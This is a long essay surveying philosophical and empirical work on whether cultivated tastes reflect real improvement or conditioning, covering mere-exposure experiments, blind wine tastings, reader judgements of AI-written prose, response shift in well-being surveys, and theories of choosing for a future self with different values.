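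The reply is convincing for ice cream. But *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) had already argued that the full-information approach was unworkable for whole lives, because the informed adviser has no satisfactory way of learning what each life is like. According to Gwern's outline of the argument, *Against utilitarianism*, an adviser who does not live the lives herself may miss things that only experience can reveal. If she lives them one after another, the early ones change how she experiences the later ones. The woman with ten years of leisure enjoys entertainment less once she loves poetry, so an adviser who experienced poetry first would not learn what entertainment is like for the woman who skipped the lessons.

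The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next. She would then experience entertainment as someone who knows nothing else does, and would agree with the earlier self. After living through the lessons, she would agree with the later self, and somebody would still have to decide between the two verdicts. Restoring all her memories at the end does not obviously help, because a person who remembers everything is a third judge with her own tastes. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

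Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the appeal of a "birds-eye point of view" on all one's possible lives. Norlin's (1995) review of the article explains why Rosati thinks this point of view may be incoherent. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Elster had a similar worry about bringing up children in the city and the countryside in alternate years. He thought they would be better informed when choosing between the two but would have "less substance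 as persons".

Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with something she cares about. To know what a tactless woman does to her friends, an adviser has to feel their discomfort. If the woman herself lacks that sympathy, the adviser's wishes will appeal to her no more than a chocolate-lover's recommendations appeal to someone who hates chocolate. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's motivations include her ideals. This answer works for the woman who would like to become a reader, because her informed self's wishes reflect an ideal she already has. It works less well for the village woman, who may never have imagined becoming a reader.

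Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. People often compare lives imperfectly, and an adviser who was right about most lives would be valuable. He also describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who wanted the ranking of lives to be accurate without being perfectly precise. A reader of Gwern's outline suggests that if some informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. These replies are sensible when one life is plainly miserable. But the disagreement about the poetry lessons comes from a difference in taste and would remain even if nobody made mistakes. The lives may be incomparable, but a school could not use that to decide whether to offer the class.

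Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments do not affect theories that require less information, such as everything the person herself is capable of knowing. The heroin user might admit, when calm and sober, that he wants to stop. The village woman could spend a month in the school before deciding. This is probably the most practical form of the criterion, and it identifies many bad decisions, but it is hard to say where to stop adding information. Loeb (1995) argues that full-information theories appeal to two intuitions, one about motivation and the other about knowledge, and that no single theory can satisfy both. For example, the woman's judgement can move her before the poetry lessons, when she does not know what poetry is like, but by the time she knows, she is no longer the person who was deciding.

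The criteria would treat the three people's approval of their own tastes as follows.

| Criterion | Village woman who does not want to read | Poetry reader | Heroin user |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Discount it if she lost interest because no school would take her | Accept it if she chose the lessons or could know how they worked | Unclear, because he may have started freely and may understand his craving |
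| Reversibility | Discount it if she wants to read once she can, but accept it, probably wrongly, if she stays indifferent | Accept it if the taste survives without books, but discount it, probably wrongly, if it fades | Accept it, wrongly, if the craving survives without the drug |
| Information | Discount it if knowing what reading is like would make her want it | Depends on whether the informed judge has her earlier or later tastes | Brandt's test may accept it, while Railton's discounts it if his informed self would want him to stop |
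| Capability | Set it aside, because she cannot read | Credit the ability to read poems, whether or not she enjoys them | Set it aside, and count what the drug prevents him from doing |

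## Experiments on trained taste and surveys with shifting standards, from 1968

Philosophers mostly used imagined cases to separate cultivation from conditioning, but part of the question is factual. Psychologists and economists have run experiments that bear on whether training helps people notice quality, or whether people come to like whatever they meet often enough. Survey researchers have a related problem, because someone whose standards have risen may rate their life the same as before even though it has improved.

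### Nonsense words and strangers' faces

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that encountering something repeatedly is enough to make a person like it more, without any reward or explanation. In his first experiment, 72 people learned to pronounce nonsense words that he passed off as Turkish. Each person saw some words 25 times, others ten times, five times, twice or once, and two words not at all. Zajonc rotated the words between groups so that a pleasant-sounding word could not distort the result. He then told people that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad the meanings were. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from those who had seen them no more than twice.

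People might have preferred the frequent words only because they had become easier to say. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-looking characters, which people saw for about two seconds at a time, and eleven of the twelve were rated more favorably after repetition. When he used yearbook photographs of male students, nine of the twelve men were rated more likeable after repetition.

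Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to ten adds about as much liking as going from ten to a hundred. This explains why other researchers found no effect when they showed people familiar English words up to ten more times, because ten more exposures hardly change how much someone likes a word they have already met a thousand times. The logarithmic pattern also means that a provider can influence people with the fewest exposures when the subject is new to them, as it usually is for a teacher's beginning students.

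Zajonc thought that new things cause unease, which fades when nothing bad happens. He mentioned young ravens, which will stare at an unfamiliar camera for hours before coming near it. He also measured the electrical conductance of people's skin, a sign of arousal, and found that their reactions to a new word weakened as they saw it repeatedly. If he was right, the first weeks of a poetry course may work partly by making poems less strange, which is useful but would work equally well for bad poems.

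Some older experiments with music look more like cultivation. Zajonc described one from 1924 in which Moore and Gilliland played jazz and classical records to people once a week for 25 weeks. The listeners came to like the classical records more, but their liking for jazz did not change. Zajonc's explanation was that repetition increases liking most for whatever is unfamiliar, and the jazz may have been familiar already. If he was right, the result does not show that the listeners had discovered which music was better. He also thought most of these older studies were badly controlled, because teachers often announced their own preferences first and students answered aloud in front of each other.

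Psychologists have replicated the basic effect many times, but liking a nonsense word slightly more is very different from loving Wordsworth's poetry. Zajonc left open whether the liking lasts and whether it eventually turns into dislike. *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning* (Zajonc, Markus and Wilson, 1974) later tested things that people disliked at first. Repetition made people rate these more favorably too, unless the experimenters paired every showing with something unpleasant.

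### Famous paintings in a lecture room

Cutting (2003), a psychologist at Cornell University, suspected that famous paintings stay famous partly because people keep seeing them. He took 66 Impressionist works from the collection of the painter Gustave Caillebotte and matched each with a similar work by the same artist. He and an assistant found 4,232 reproductions of these 132 works in 980 books in the university's libraries. When students saw the colour pairs side by side, they preferred the more often reproduced picture 57 per cent of the time, although they claimed to recognize fewer than 3 per cent of the images. The preference was stronger when one picture had appeared much more often than the other.

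Children aged six to nine did not share this preference, choosing the more reproduced picture only 51 per cent of the time. They agreed with each other fairly well and seemed to like bright colours. Cutting thought this counted against the idea that the better-known pictures are simply better, since children lack adults' years of exposure to art. But a defender of cultivation would also expect children to miss what is good in a Degas, because nobody has taught them to see it yet.

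Cutting's most direct evidence came from an experiment in his own lectures. At the start of 21 classes, he showed a dozen or so paintings for two seconds each, without comment. The paintings came from 51 pairs, and over the term students saw the less reproduced picture in each pair four times and the more reproduced one once. At the class after these 21, 116 students chose between the pictures in each pair. They picked the more reproduced picture 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent in a similar class two years earlier. Cutting argued that if students had been judging quality alone, a few brief viewings would have made no difference.

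This is good evidence that exposure influences taste, but rather weak evidence that nothing else does. A typical student would have chosen the better-known picture in about 29 of the 51 pairs in the earlier class and in 24 or 25 in the later one, so the extra glimpses account for a net change of only four or five choices. Both pictures in a pair were by the same accomplished painter, and usually on the same sort of subject, so they may not have differed much in quality. Cutting accepted that quality might play some part, but he preferred to explain all the results by exposure because that needs only one process, though it seems reasonable to suppose that two processes are at work. Some of the change could also have come from differences between the students, because he compared two different classes.

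Cutting's students also received no instruction. In an earlier group of 112, those who had taken a course in art history had much the same preferences as the rest. Only 17 per cent had taken one, so this is weak evidence about what a good course could do.

### Whether bad paintings also grow on people

If exposure produces liking for anything, it should help bad paintings as much as good ones. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) tested this in an experiment called "Mere Exposure to Bad Art". They followed the basic pattern of Cutting's study but used both good and bad art (University of Leeds, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*). Two groups then rated how much they liked each painting. The paintings included a winter scene by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais and *A Peaceful Retreat* by the popular American painter Thomas Kinkade (Hyperallergic, *Bad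 Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms*).

The researchers concluded that "mere exposure to bad art makes people like it less", as quoted in Improbable Research's *“Mere Exposure to Bad Art” and The Museum of Bad Art* (2013). Meskin, in *Bad Art*, writes more cautiously that exposure "may decrease" liking. A simple exposure theory instead predicts that exposure increases liking. One natural explanation for the result is that looking again gives people time to notice what is wrong with a bad painting and what is right with a better one. If so, repeated looking is a modest form of training, and the liking it produces is some evidence of quality.

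But the researchers had to decide which paintings were bad. Meskin and colleagues had considered using some deliberately crude works, but found after a while that they had started to like them. They then dropped these works from the experiment, reasoning that familiarity should have made them less appealing if they were bad. This is a strange way to test whether bad art grows on people. Suppose that 20 paintings are equally bad, and that for reasons unconnected with quality, viewers come to like ten of them more and the other ten less. A researcher who discards the ten he came to like more will probably find that other people also come to like the remaining ones less. Mill's explanation of why people give up poetry carries the same risk.

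The researchers did not choose Kinkade only in this way, since many critics already despised him. Because of his reputation, viewers may also have learned to find such paintings embarrassing before they took part. Each showing would then have come with a small unpleasant feeling, and Zajonc and colleagues found that repetition does not increase liking under that condition. The experiment counts against the view that people will come to like anything they see repeatedly, but it is less clear whether the viewers disliked Kinkade's work because of what they saw or because of what they had learned to think of it.

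### Wine without the label

A blind tasting prevents people from judging wine by its reputation. Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, collected 6,175 ratings of 523 wines from 506 volunteers at 17 tastings in the United States. The wines cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which wine was which. Each taster rated a wine as bad, okay, good or great before discussing it with anyone, and the researchers coded these ratings from 1 to 4. About 12 per cent of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

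Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones, and trained tasters seemed to like them slightly more. The researchers fitted a line to each group, in which *P* is the price in dollars:

untrained rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln *P*

trained rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln *P*

| Price of the bottle | Predicted rating by an untrained taster | Predicted rating by a trained taster |
|---|---|---|
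| $5 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| $25.70 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| $100 | 2.12 | 2.30 |

The lines cross at $25.70. Below that price, which covers most of what people drink, trained tasters enjoy their wine less than other people do. On these figures, someone who always buys $5 bottles would be better off without the course. This fits Mill's claim that people with higher faculties need more to make them happy.

The differences are small, and price explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. The gap between the two slopes is reasonably secure statistically, but the trained tasters' own slope is not, so their ratings may have been unrelated to price. More fundamentally, as Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge, training may have changed these people's taste, or people with unusual palates may be the ones who sign up for wine courses. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people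 to courses and test them blind before and after.

Even a randomized course would not show whether expensive wine is better. Price is only a rough guide to quality, and it depends partly on experts. Other economists had found that high scores from the critic Robert Parker raise the price of Bordeaux. If a course teaches people to like what Parker likes, and shops charge more for those wines, then trained drinkers will prefer more expensive wine in a blind test whether or not Parker has good judgement. The test would show that they can taste a real difference between the wines, but people who learn to taste a difference can learn to prefer either wine.

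Goldstein and colleagues describe a simpler experiment in which Roman Weil tested separately whether ordinary drinkers could tell two wines apart and which they preferred. He gave them three glasses, two from one bottle and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. One bottle came from a good year and the other from a bad year, and their prices were very different. People chose correctly 41 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. If everyone who could not tell guessed at random, only about one person in nine could taste the difference. Those who chose correctly were about as likely to prefer the bad year as the good one.

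### Two juries for the same prose

When trained and untrained judges disagree, the result depends on which judges are chosen. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the judgements of 28 people with advanced training in creative writing, nearly all from master's programmes, with those of 516 other readers who had been to college. The trained writers and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. Both groups of readers then chose the better written of two passages without knowing who or what had produced them, and the trained writers never judged their own work.

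In the first round, the researchers gave the AI models only instructions and 20 sample passages. In the second, they fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

| How the AI learned the author's style | Chance that a trained writer chose the AI passage | Chance that a general reader chose it |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and samples | about 27% | about 57% |
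| From the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

The figures in the first row come from converting the study's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. In that round, the trained writers preferred the human writing and the general readers preferred the AI's, so a publisher's choice between them would have depended on which group it asked. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, the general readers by a wider margin. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the study is more useful as evidence about the judges than about what AI can write.

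It provides some of the best evidence that training helps people detect something. Software for spotting AI text flagged 97 per cent of the passages from the first round and only 3 per cent from the second. The trained writers tended to reject the passages that the software flagged, partly because those passages were full of clichés. General readers were much less sensitive to this. Once fine-tuning removed the clichés, the trained writers' objection largely disappeared. So they were reacting to a feature of the text that software could also find, and they did not know which passages were the AI's.

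The trained writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained writers scored 0.41 on writing quality in the first round and the general readers scored 0.08. The trained writers' agreement would be stronger evidence of quality if they had formed their tastes independently. Nearly all of them had been through similar programmes, which teach people to dislike clichés, so their shared education could explain much of the agreement. Readers who have met fewer clichés may also be right to mind them less, because a phrase is stale only to someone who has heard it before.

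Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons that 131 general readers and a group of trained writers gave for their judgments of 450-word passages. The general readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, and what particular images and sentences contributed, so they evidently found more in the passages to interest them.

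A few weeks later, the first author interviewed 21 of the writers about having preferred AI passages. Some questioned their criteria for good writing, and some lost confidence in their ability to recognize it. Others decided that the point of writing lay in the process and the intention behind it rather than in the quality of the result. That may well be a wiser view, but they adopted it after reaching a conclusion they disliked by their old standard, so the change looks a little like rationalizing a disappointment.

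Asking more judges does not remove the disagreement. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by humans and AI, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. A bigger sample measures those readers' preferences more precisely, but an official who wanted to know what trained writers like would still have to ask trained writers.

### When a six no longer means the same thing

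Taste experiments usually compare one group of people with another, but a well-being survey often compares people with their earlier selves. Researchers who evaluate training courses noticed early on that this kind of comparison can mislead. George Howard and colleagues (1979), in *Internal Invalidity in Pretest-Posttest Self-Report Evaluations*, discussed a communication workshop meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the workshop than before it. When the researchers interviewed them, some explained that they had not realized at the start how dogmatic they were. The workshop had taught them what being dogmatic meant in practice, so they rated themselves more severely.

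Response shift is a change in a questionnaire answer caused by a change in the respondent's standards rather than in the thing rated. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating Response Shift into Health-Related Quality of Life Research*, distinguished three forms. They were interested in patients, who often report a surprisingly good quality of life after a serious illness, but a course of poetry lessons could also produce all three forms.

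- In recalibration, the person changes what each number stands for. An evening that once deserved an 8 now deserves a 5, because she knows how good an evening can be.
- In reprioritization, she gives different weights to the parts of her life. Suppose she rates her work at 8 and her leisure at 4. If work counts for three-quarters of the total, her life scores 7. If the lessons persuade her that leisure should count for three-quarters, it scores 5, although neither her work nor her leisure has changed.
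- In reconceptualization, she changes her idea of what she is rating. "Good leisure" used to mean rest, and now it also means being absorbed in something difficult.

Survey analysts usually want to remove response shift as a source of error. Doing so for cultivation would be a mistake, or at least a strange way to measure its benefits, because the lessons were partly meant to change the person's standards.

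### Asking people to rate their past again

Howard and his colleagues recommended what researchers now call the then-test. After the course, people rate themselves as they are now and then as they were before it. Since they give both ratings in one sitting, they should be using the same standard for both. The difference between their new rating of the past and the rating they gave before the course is an estimate of how far their standard has moved.

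Suppose a woman scores her leisure out of 10 by comparing the hours she enjoys each week with the number that would satisfy her completely. Before taking poetry lessons, she enjoys 12 hours and would be satisfied with 20, so she answers 6. After the lessons, she enjoys 18 hours but would need 30, so her score is still 6 even though her enjoyable hours have gone up by half. In a then-test, she would rescore the earlier 12 hours against her new standard of 30 and answer 4. The researcher would conclude that she had gained 2 points and that her standard had risen.

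The method relies on her memory. Suppose instead that the lessons did nothing, so she still enjoys 12 hours and would still be satisfied with 20. Because she paid for the course, she assumes it helped and wrongly remembers enjoying only 8 hours before it. She will give the same answers of 6, 6 and 4.

| | The lessons worked and her standard rose | The lessons failed and her memory changed |
|---|---|---|
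| Hours enjoyed before and after | 12 and 18 | 12 and 12 |
| Hours that would satisfy her before and after | 20 and 30 | 20 and 20 |
| Hours she remembers enjoying before | 12 | 8 |
| Rating given before the lessons | 6 | 6 |
| Rating given after the lessons | 6 | 6 |
| Later rating of the time before the lessons | 4 | 4 |

In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) found this kind of false memory among students who took a study skills course that did not improve their grades. Afterwards, the students remembered their original skills as worse than they had reported at the time. Students still waiting for a place on the course showed no such bias. Researchers should therefore be especially careful to check what people remember of their earlier state after a programme of improvement.

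Even with perfect recall and a better questionnaire, the analyst would still have to choose which standard to use. In the first column, the woman gains 2 points if she judges both periods by her new standard. She gains 3 by her old standard, under which her 18 hours would have scored 9. At the official British value of £15,920 a point, the lessons bring her £31,840 a year by the new standard, £47,760 by the old one, or nothing if the analyst uses the ratings as she gave them.

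### Educated people with the same pay

In *Satisfaction and Comparison Income*, the economists Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald (1996) found early evidence that education may raise the standard by which people judge their circumstances. In a survey of about 5,000 British workers, those with more education were markedly less satisfied with their jobs than less educated workers on the same income. Workers also tended to be less satisfied when people with similar characteristics earned more. A graduate earning £25,000 might be less satisfied than a school-leaver on the same pay because she compares herself with graduates earning £35,000.

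These findings don't show that education makes people miserable. Higher pay is one of education's main benefits, and comparing people with the same pay leaves it out. A graduate who earns no more than a school-leaver may also be in an unsuitable job or have had bad luck, so the two may differ in more than their schooling. The workers were also rating only their jobs. Someone who is bored at the office because she would rather be reading history could still enjoy her evenings more than any of her colleagues do.

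Andrew Clark, Akiko Kamesaka and Teruyuki Tamura (2015), in *Rising Aspirations Dampen Satisfaction*, tested the explanation more directly with a Japanese survey that asked people how happy they aspired to be. More educated people had higher aspirations, and the economists estimated that these higher aspirations cancelled about half of education's benefit to reported happiness.

How to interpret the other half depends on how aspirations work. If wanting more makes a person feel worse from day to day, that is a real drawback of her education, and the survey result correctly includes it. If she feels just as well as before but rates her life by a stricter standard, the survey understates her gain. Both may be true of the same person. The Japanese figures show how far aspirations and answers move together, but they can't be used to tell whether a graduate feels worse or is only rating her life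 more strictly.

### Whether people keep to one scale

Mark Fabian's *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis* (2022) examines whether people use a satisfaction scale the same way from year to year. People who think their lives are improving may give the same number every time because they are using a different scale to answer the same question, which Fabian calls scale norming. Someone whose scale has changed may enjoy a new house as much as ever, unlike someone who has got used to it. Fabian ran two surveys, with 278 and 1,050 people, designed to make faulty memory an unlikely explanation for the results. He found evidence of scale norming in both, and concluded that it makes life satisfaction a risky basis for weighing the costs and benefits of policies.

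*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik, 2025) applied a similar idea to a whole country. Americans became much richer in the second half of the twentieth century, yet their average reported life satisfaction hardly rose. Prati and Senik used old surveys in which people rated both their past and present lives. They compared the ratings of past life with ratings given at the time to estimate how far the scale had shifted. After correcting for this shift, they found that Americans' well-being had risen substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s.

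The correction works like a then-test, so it depends on people's memories. Prati and Senik had found in an earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), that memories of past well-being are biased. People who are happy now tend to exaggerate how much their lives have improved, and unhappy people how much theirs have worsened. Since most Americans in these surveys were fairly satisfied, some of the improvement that the correction recovered could come from biased memory. The result probably gives reason to doubt that well-being stayed the same, but the size of the gain is still uncertain.

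Evidence from people's behaviour is more favourable to satisfaction scales. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used about 700,000 observations of people in three countries over several decades. People who gave low ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave later. The relationship was nearly linear, so a fall from 7 to 6 raised the predicted chance of leaving about as much as a fall from 4 to 3. Such a pattern would be very unlikely if people chose numbers at random.

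This makes it reasonable to treat a rating as a report of how someone judges her situation now, but it helps less when her way of judging has changed. Suppose a woman belongs to a book club that reads only thrillers. After she takes poetry lessons, her rating of the club falls from 7 to 4, and she leaves. Both ratings predicted her behaviour correctly, since she was content to stay when she rated the club 7. A researcher who followed her for years could predict much of what she does next, but would still have no evidence about whether she used to expect too little of a book club or now expects too much.

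## Choosing for a later self who will judge differently, from 1984

Surveys and taste experiments measure a change in someone's standards after it has happened. The woman with ten years of leisure has to decide beforehand whether to take the poetry lessons, knowing she will judge the result by standards she does not yet have. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether her decision should depend on her present desires, her future ones, or even her past ones.

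### A man who no longer wants to be a poet

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered someone who, from age 7 to 24, wanted above all to be a poet. He knew other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later lost the desire. Now he has no desire to write poems, although he thinks poetry is as worthwhile as ever. Parfit asked whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now.

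If a person's good consists in satisfying the desires of his whole life, seventeen years of strong desire ought to count for something, though most people would say they do not. But if he can ignore those years merely because he no longer has the desire, it is not clear why he should care about desires he does not have yet. This is a problem for the woman, because the case for the lessons depends almost entirely on what she will want later.

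One way out is to say that many desires are conditional on our still having them later. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. Similarly, the woman probably wants to watch comedies in nine years only if she still likes them. Other desires don't have this condition. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to succeed, while knowing that the feeling would soon fade. He wanted her to succeed even if he later forgot her.

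Desires that rest on values are harder to deal with. Parfit took an example from Thomas Nagel of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If these are mere preferences, he should avoid signing petitions that might embarrass him in middle age. But if he thinks his future values worthless, Parfit argued, he cannot rationally give them the same weight as the values he now believes in. If he instead expects to grow wiser, he should give his future values more weight, but Parfit pointed out that he has then in effect already changed his mind. He might also expect to get worse, like the many poets whose selections of their own work deteriorate from one edition to the next.

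So a woman who is still bored by poems has a reason to take the lessons now if she believes they will improve her judgement, and a reason to refuse if she expects them to turn her into a snob. She could rate entertainment at 5 and poetry at 1 in either case. Neither her ratings nor the prediction that her tastes will change shows which belief is right.

### How each life feels to the person leading it

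Carroll and colleagues turned the poet's case into a formal problem in which he would dislike a poet's life once he was leading it. The Swedish philosopher Krister Bykvist had discussed a similar difficulty about marriage. His *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) imagines someone who would prefer being single if she married and being married if she stayed single. Its companion paper, *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), explains how this could happen. Being married would give her perfectionist standards for marriage that her own could not meet, while being single would leave her less demanding.

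Bykvist's principle is that how a person would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. To compare two lives, we should take her attitude to each one while she is leading it. One of his sets of numbers fits the marriage case if we take his first life to be the married one:

| | Her rating of married life | Her rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
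| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Only the −2 and the 6 count, so she should stay single. Bykvist calls this thinking "diagonally", after the position of the two numbers. If she stays single, she will think that marriage would have been better, but her 8 is for a marriage she has not experienced.

If each self rates the years she lives through, the principle puts the woman's lessons ahead by 70 to 50, the same result as the yearly sum. It also gives a reason to ignore her later, lower opinion of entertainment, because if she takes the lessons she does not live the life in which she chose entertainment. A provider such as a school therefore could not earn credit by teaching its pupils to despise whatever they would otherwise have done.

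The principle requires both selves to rate lives on the same scale, and it has a stranger consequence. Suppose a woman leading a simple life would rate it at 0 and a cultivated life at −2, but if she led the cultivated life, she would rate the simple one at 8 and her own at 6. She prefers the simple life in both cases. Economists such as Harsanyi treated such agreement as the one safe comparison when tastes change. Bykvist rejects this view because she would be indifferent to the simple life while leading it, but glad of the cultivated life while leading that one. In *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, Bykvist accepts that a life can be better for someone even if she would not rank it higher while leading it.

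Bykvist has a good reason to distrust agreement, because it can lead in a circle. His example follows the same pattern as the man who moves from chess to gardening to fishing and back. But a school that relied on his principle could override a preference that both of a pupil's selves share because of a doubtful comparison between their scales. The school would also need another way to rule out conditioning, which brings the woman 70 points too. Bykvist sets that problem aside by assuming that all the attitudes he compares are already rational, autonomous and authentic.

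Bykvist later applied the same idea to different periods of one life. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects that it ignores attitudes that matter. In her version of Nagel's example, a young man rates his adventurous youth at 10 and his quiet old age at −5, and Bykvist would leave out the −5. Moreno thinks whether he should depends on what the −5 means. It may mean only that the young man would hate to live quietly now. Someone who loves grapes, but knows she will stop liking them, doesn't mind whether her older self eats any. But if the young man is dismayed that he will end up living quietly, he is already disappointed, and leaving that out seems arbitrary.

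The woman's low rating of poetry is probably like the taste for grapes. A devout student who dreads losing his faith at university has the other kind of attitude. Even if he loses his faith and is content, his earlier dread was a real objection to the change. A provider who counted only how he felt about each stage of his life while he was living it would miss that objection.

### Putting a value on the unknown

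The woman's decision was easier than most because she knew all the ratings in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know such ratings in advance for some of their biggest decisions. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes her definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience, and personally transformative if it substantially changes her point of view, for example by revising her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example that can be both.

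In the standard theory of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, and picks the option with the highest expected value. If the value of becoming a parent depends on what it will be like for her, and she cannot know that, she cannot assign it a value. Bykvist explains in a commentary on Paul that the change of preferences is a separate problem. Someone devoted to her career may expect parenthood to make her devoted to her family, and she has to decide whether to choose by her present preferences or by the ones she expects to have.

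An obvious reply is that not knowing a value is just another kind of uncertainty. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, calls this the fine-graining response. The woman could ask people who have finished the course. Suppose that a proportion *p* of them came to rate a year of poetry at 8, while the rest never took to it and went back to entertainment at 5. If she succeeds, her ten years will be worth 70 points. If she fails, they will be worth −2 + (9 × 5) = 43. Her expected total is

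43 + 27*p*

which is more than the 50 points from entertainment if *p* is above 7/27, or about 26 per cent. She can make this calculation without having any idea what it is like to enjoy a poem.

Paul answers that a person who chooses this way is not choosing authentically, because she relies on facts about other people instead of her own sense of what she values. Another philosopher, Sarah Moss, doubts that such evidence gives the person the knowledge about herself she would need. These worries seem reasonable about having a child but exaggerated about an evening class, since people often choose restaurants and holidays on strangers' recommendations. The bigger limitation is that the calculation deals only with her ignorance. Most of the 70 points come from her later ratings, and even if she were certain of them, she would still have to decide whether they should count.

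Paul proposed that people could make such choices for the sake of revelation, that is, to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes her as saying that even choices that bring hardship or lower well-being involve some revelation. This gives the woman a reason she can act on now, since she may be curious about poetry before she likes it. But she would also discover something new by taking heroin or undergoing the year of conditioning. Curiosity can make it reasonable to try a change, but it isn't evidence that the change would be good for her.

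### A standard for policy when the policy changes the judge

Governments face the same choice on other people's behalf. According to Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test in 2008 for when a government may nudge people, which means steering their choices without forbidding any. The nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, explain that this test appeals to liberals because it gives authority to the choosers, who are in a unique position to know whether a choice has made them better off.

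The test works well when the nudge does not change the chooser's standards. If a canteen moves the fruit to the front, a customer who has been trying to lose weight can approve by the standards she had when she walked in. But suppose a council automatically enrols everyone who retires in a poetry class, which they can leave with a phone call. A man who stays and comes to love poetry will approve. If the council had enrolled him in a television club instead, he might have approved just as warmly. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way.

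The council could try to avoid this by fixing when people make the judgement. If it asks them before they enrol, it can never offer anything they must learn to like, unless they already hope to like it. If it asks them afterwards, any influence that works will pass, including conditioning. Paul and Sunstein think an independent standard of welfare might settle the matter, though they see serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared. Bykvist's principle would be one candidate, but its difficulties about scale would remain.

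Some choices also lead to regret whichever option a person takes. Pettigrew describes a woman called Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the finished book would meet her present standards but not her new ones. She would then wish she had not bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her old standards and wish she had. This is a fairly ordinary effect of cultivation, since people who practise an art often become harder to please with their own work. A government that offered only options people would approve of afterwards would have none to offer her, and might well discourage the people who were learning most.

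Another of Pettigrew's characters shows that later approval can be sincere and still be a poor reason for a choice. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would make a child conceived now extremely likely to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waited three months, there would be no such risk. If she went ahead now, she would come to love that particular child and would not wish she had had a different one, but that is hardly a reason to conceive now. The harm falls mainly on the child, so this is not a pure example of someone choosing for herself. But nobody has manipulated Deborah, and her later gladness would be admirable even though she should have waited.

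### The student in the music appreciation class

The American philosopher Agnes Callard rejects the idea that choosing to become a parent is like standing at the edge of a cliff and deciding whether to jump. According to Thomason's *Aspiration*, which describes Callard's 2018 book of the same name, people who become parents have often spent years imagining it, learning about it and watching other people's children. When they say "let's go for it", they are taking one step in a long process of gradually acquiring the values that they will have as parents.

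In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Callard asks why anyone would take a class in music appreciation. The natural answer is the value of classical music, but a student needs the class because she doesn't yet see that value. If she enrols only to get an easy grade, she has a perfectly good reason, but she isn't trying to become someone who loves music.

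Callard calls the missing kind of reason "proleptic", which roughly means anticipating. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), the student acts for the sake of a value she knows she grasps imperfectly and feels a need to grasp better. She may still have to bribe herself to sit through a symphony, but she does so because the bribes help her learn to enjoy the music, and she hopes to do without them eventually.

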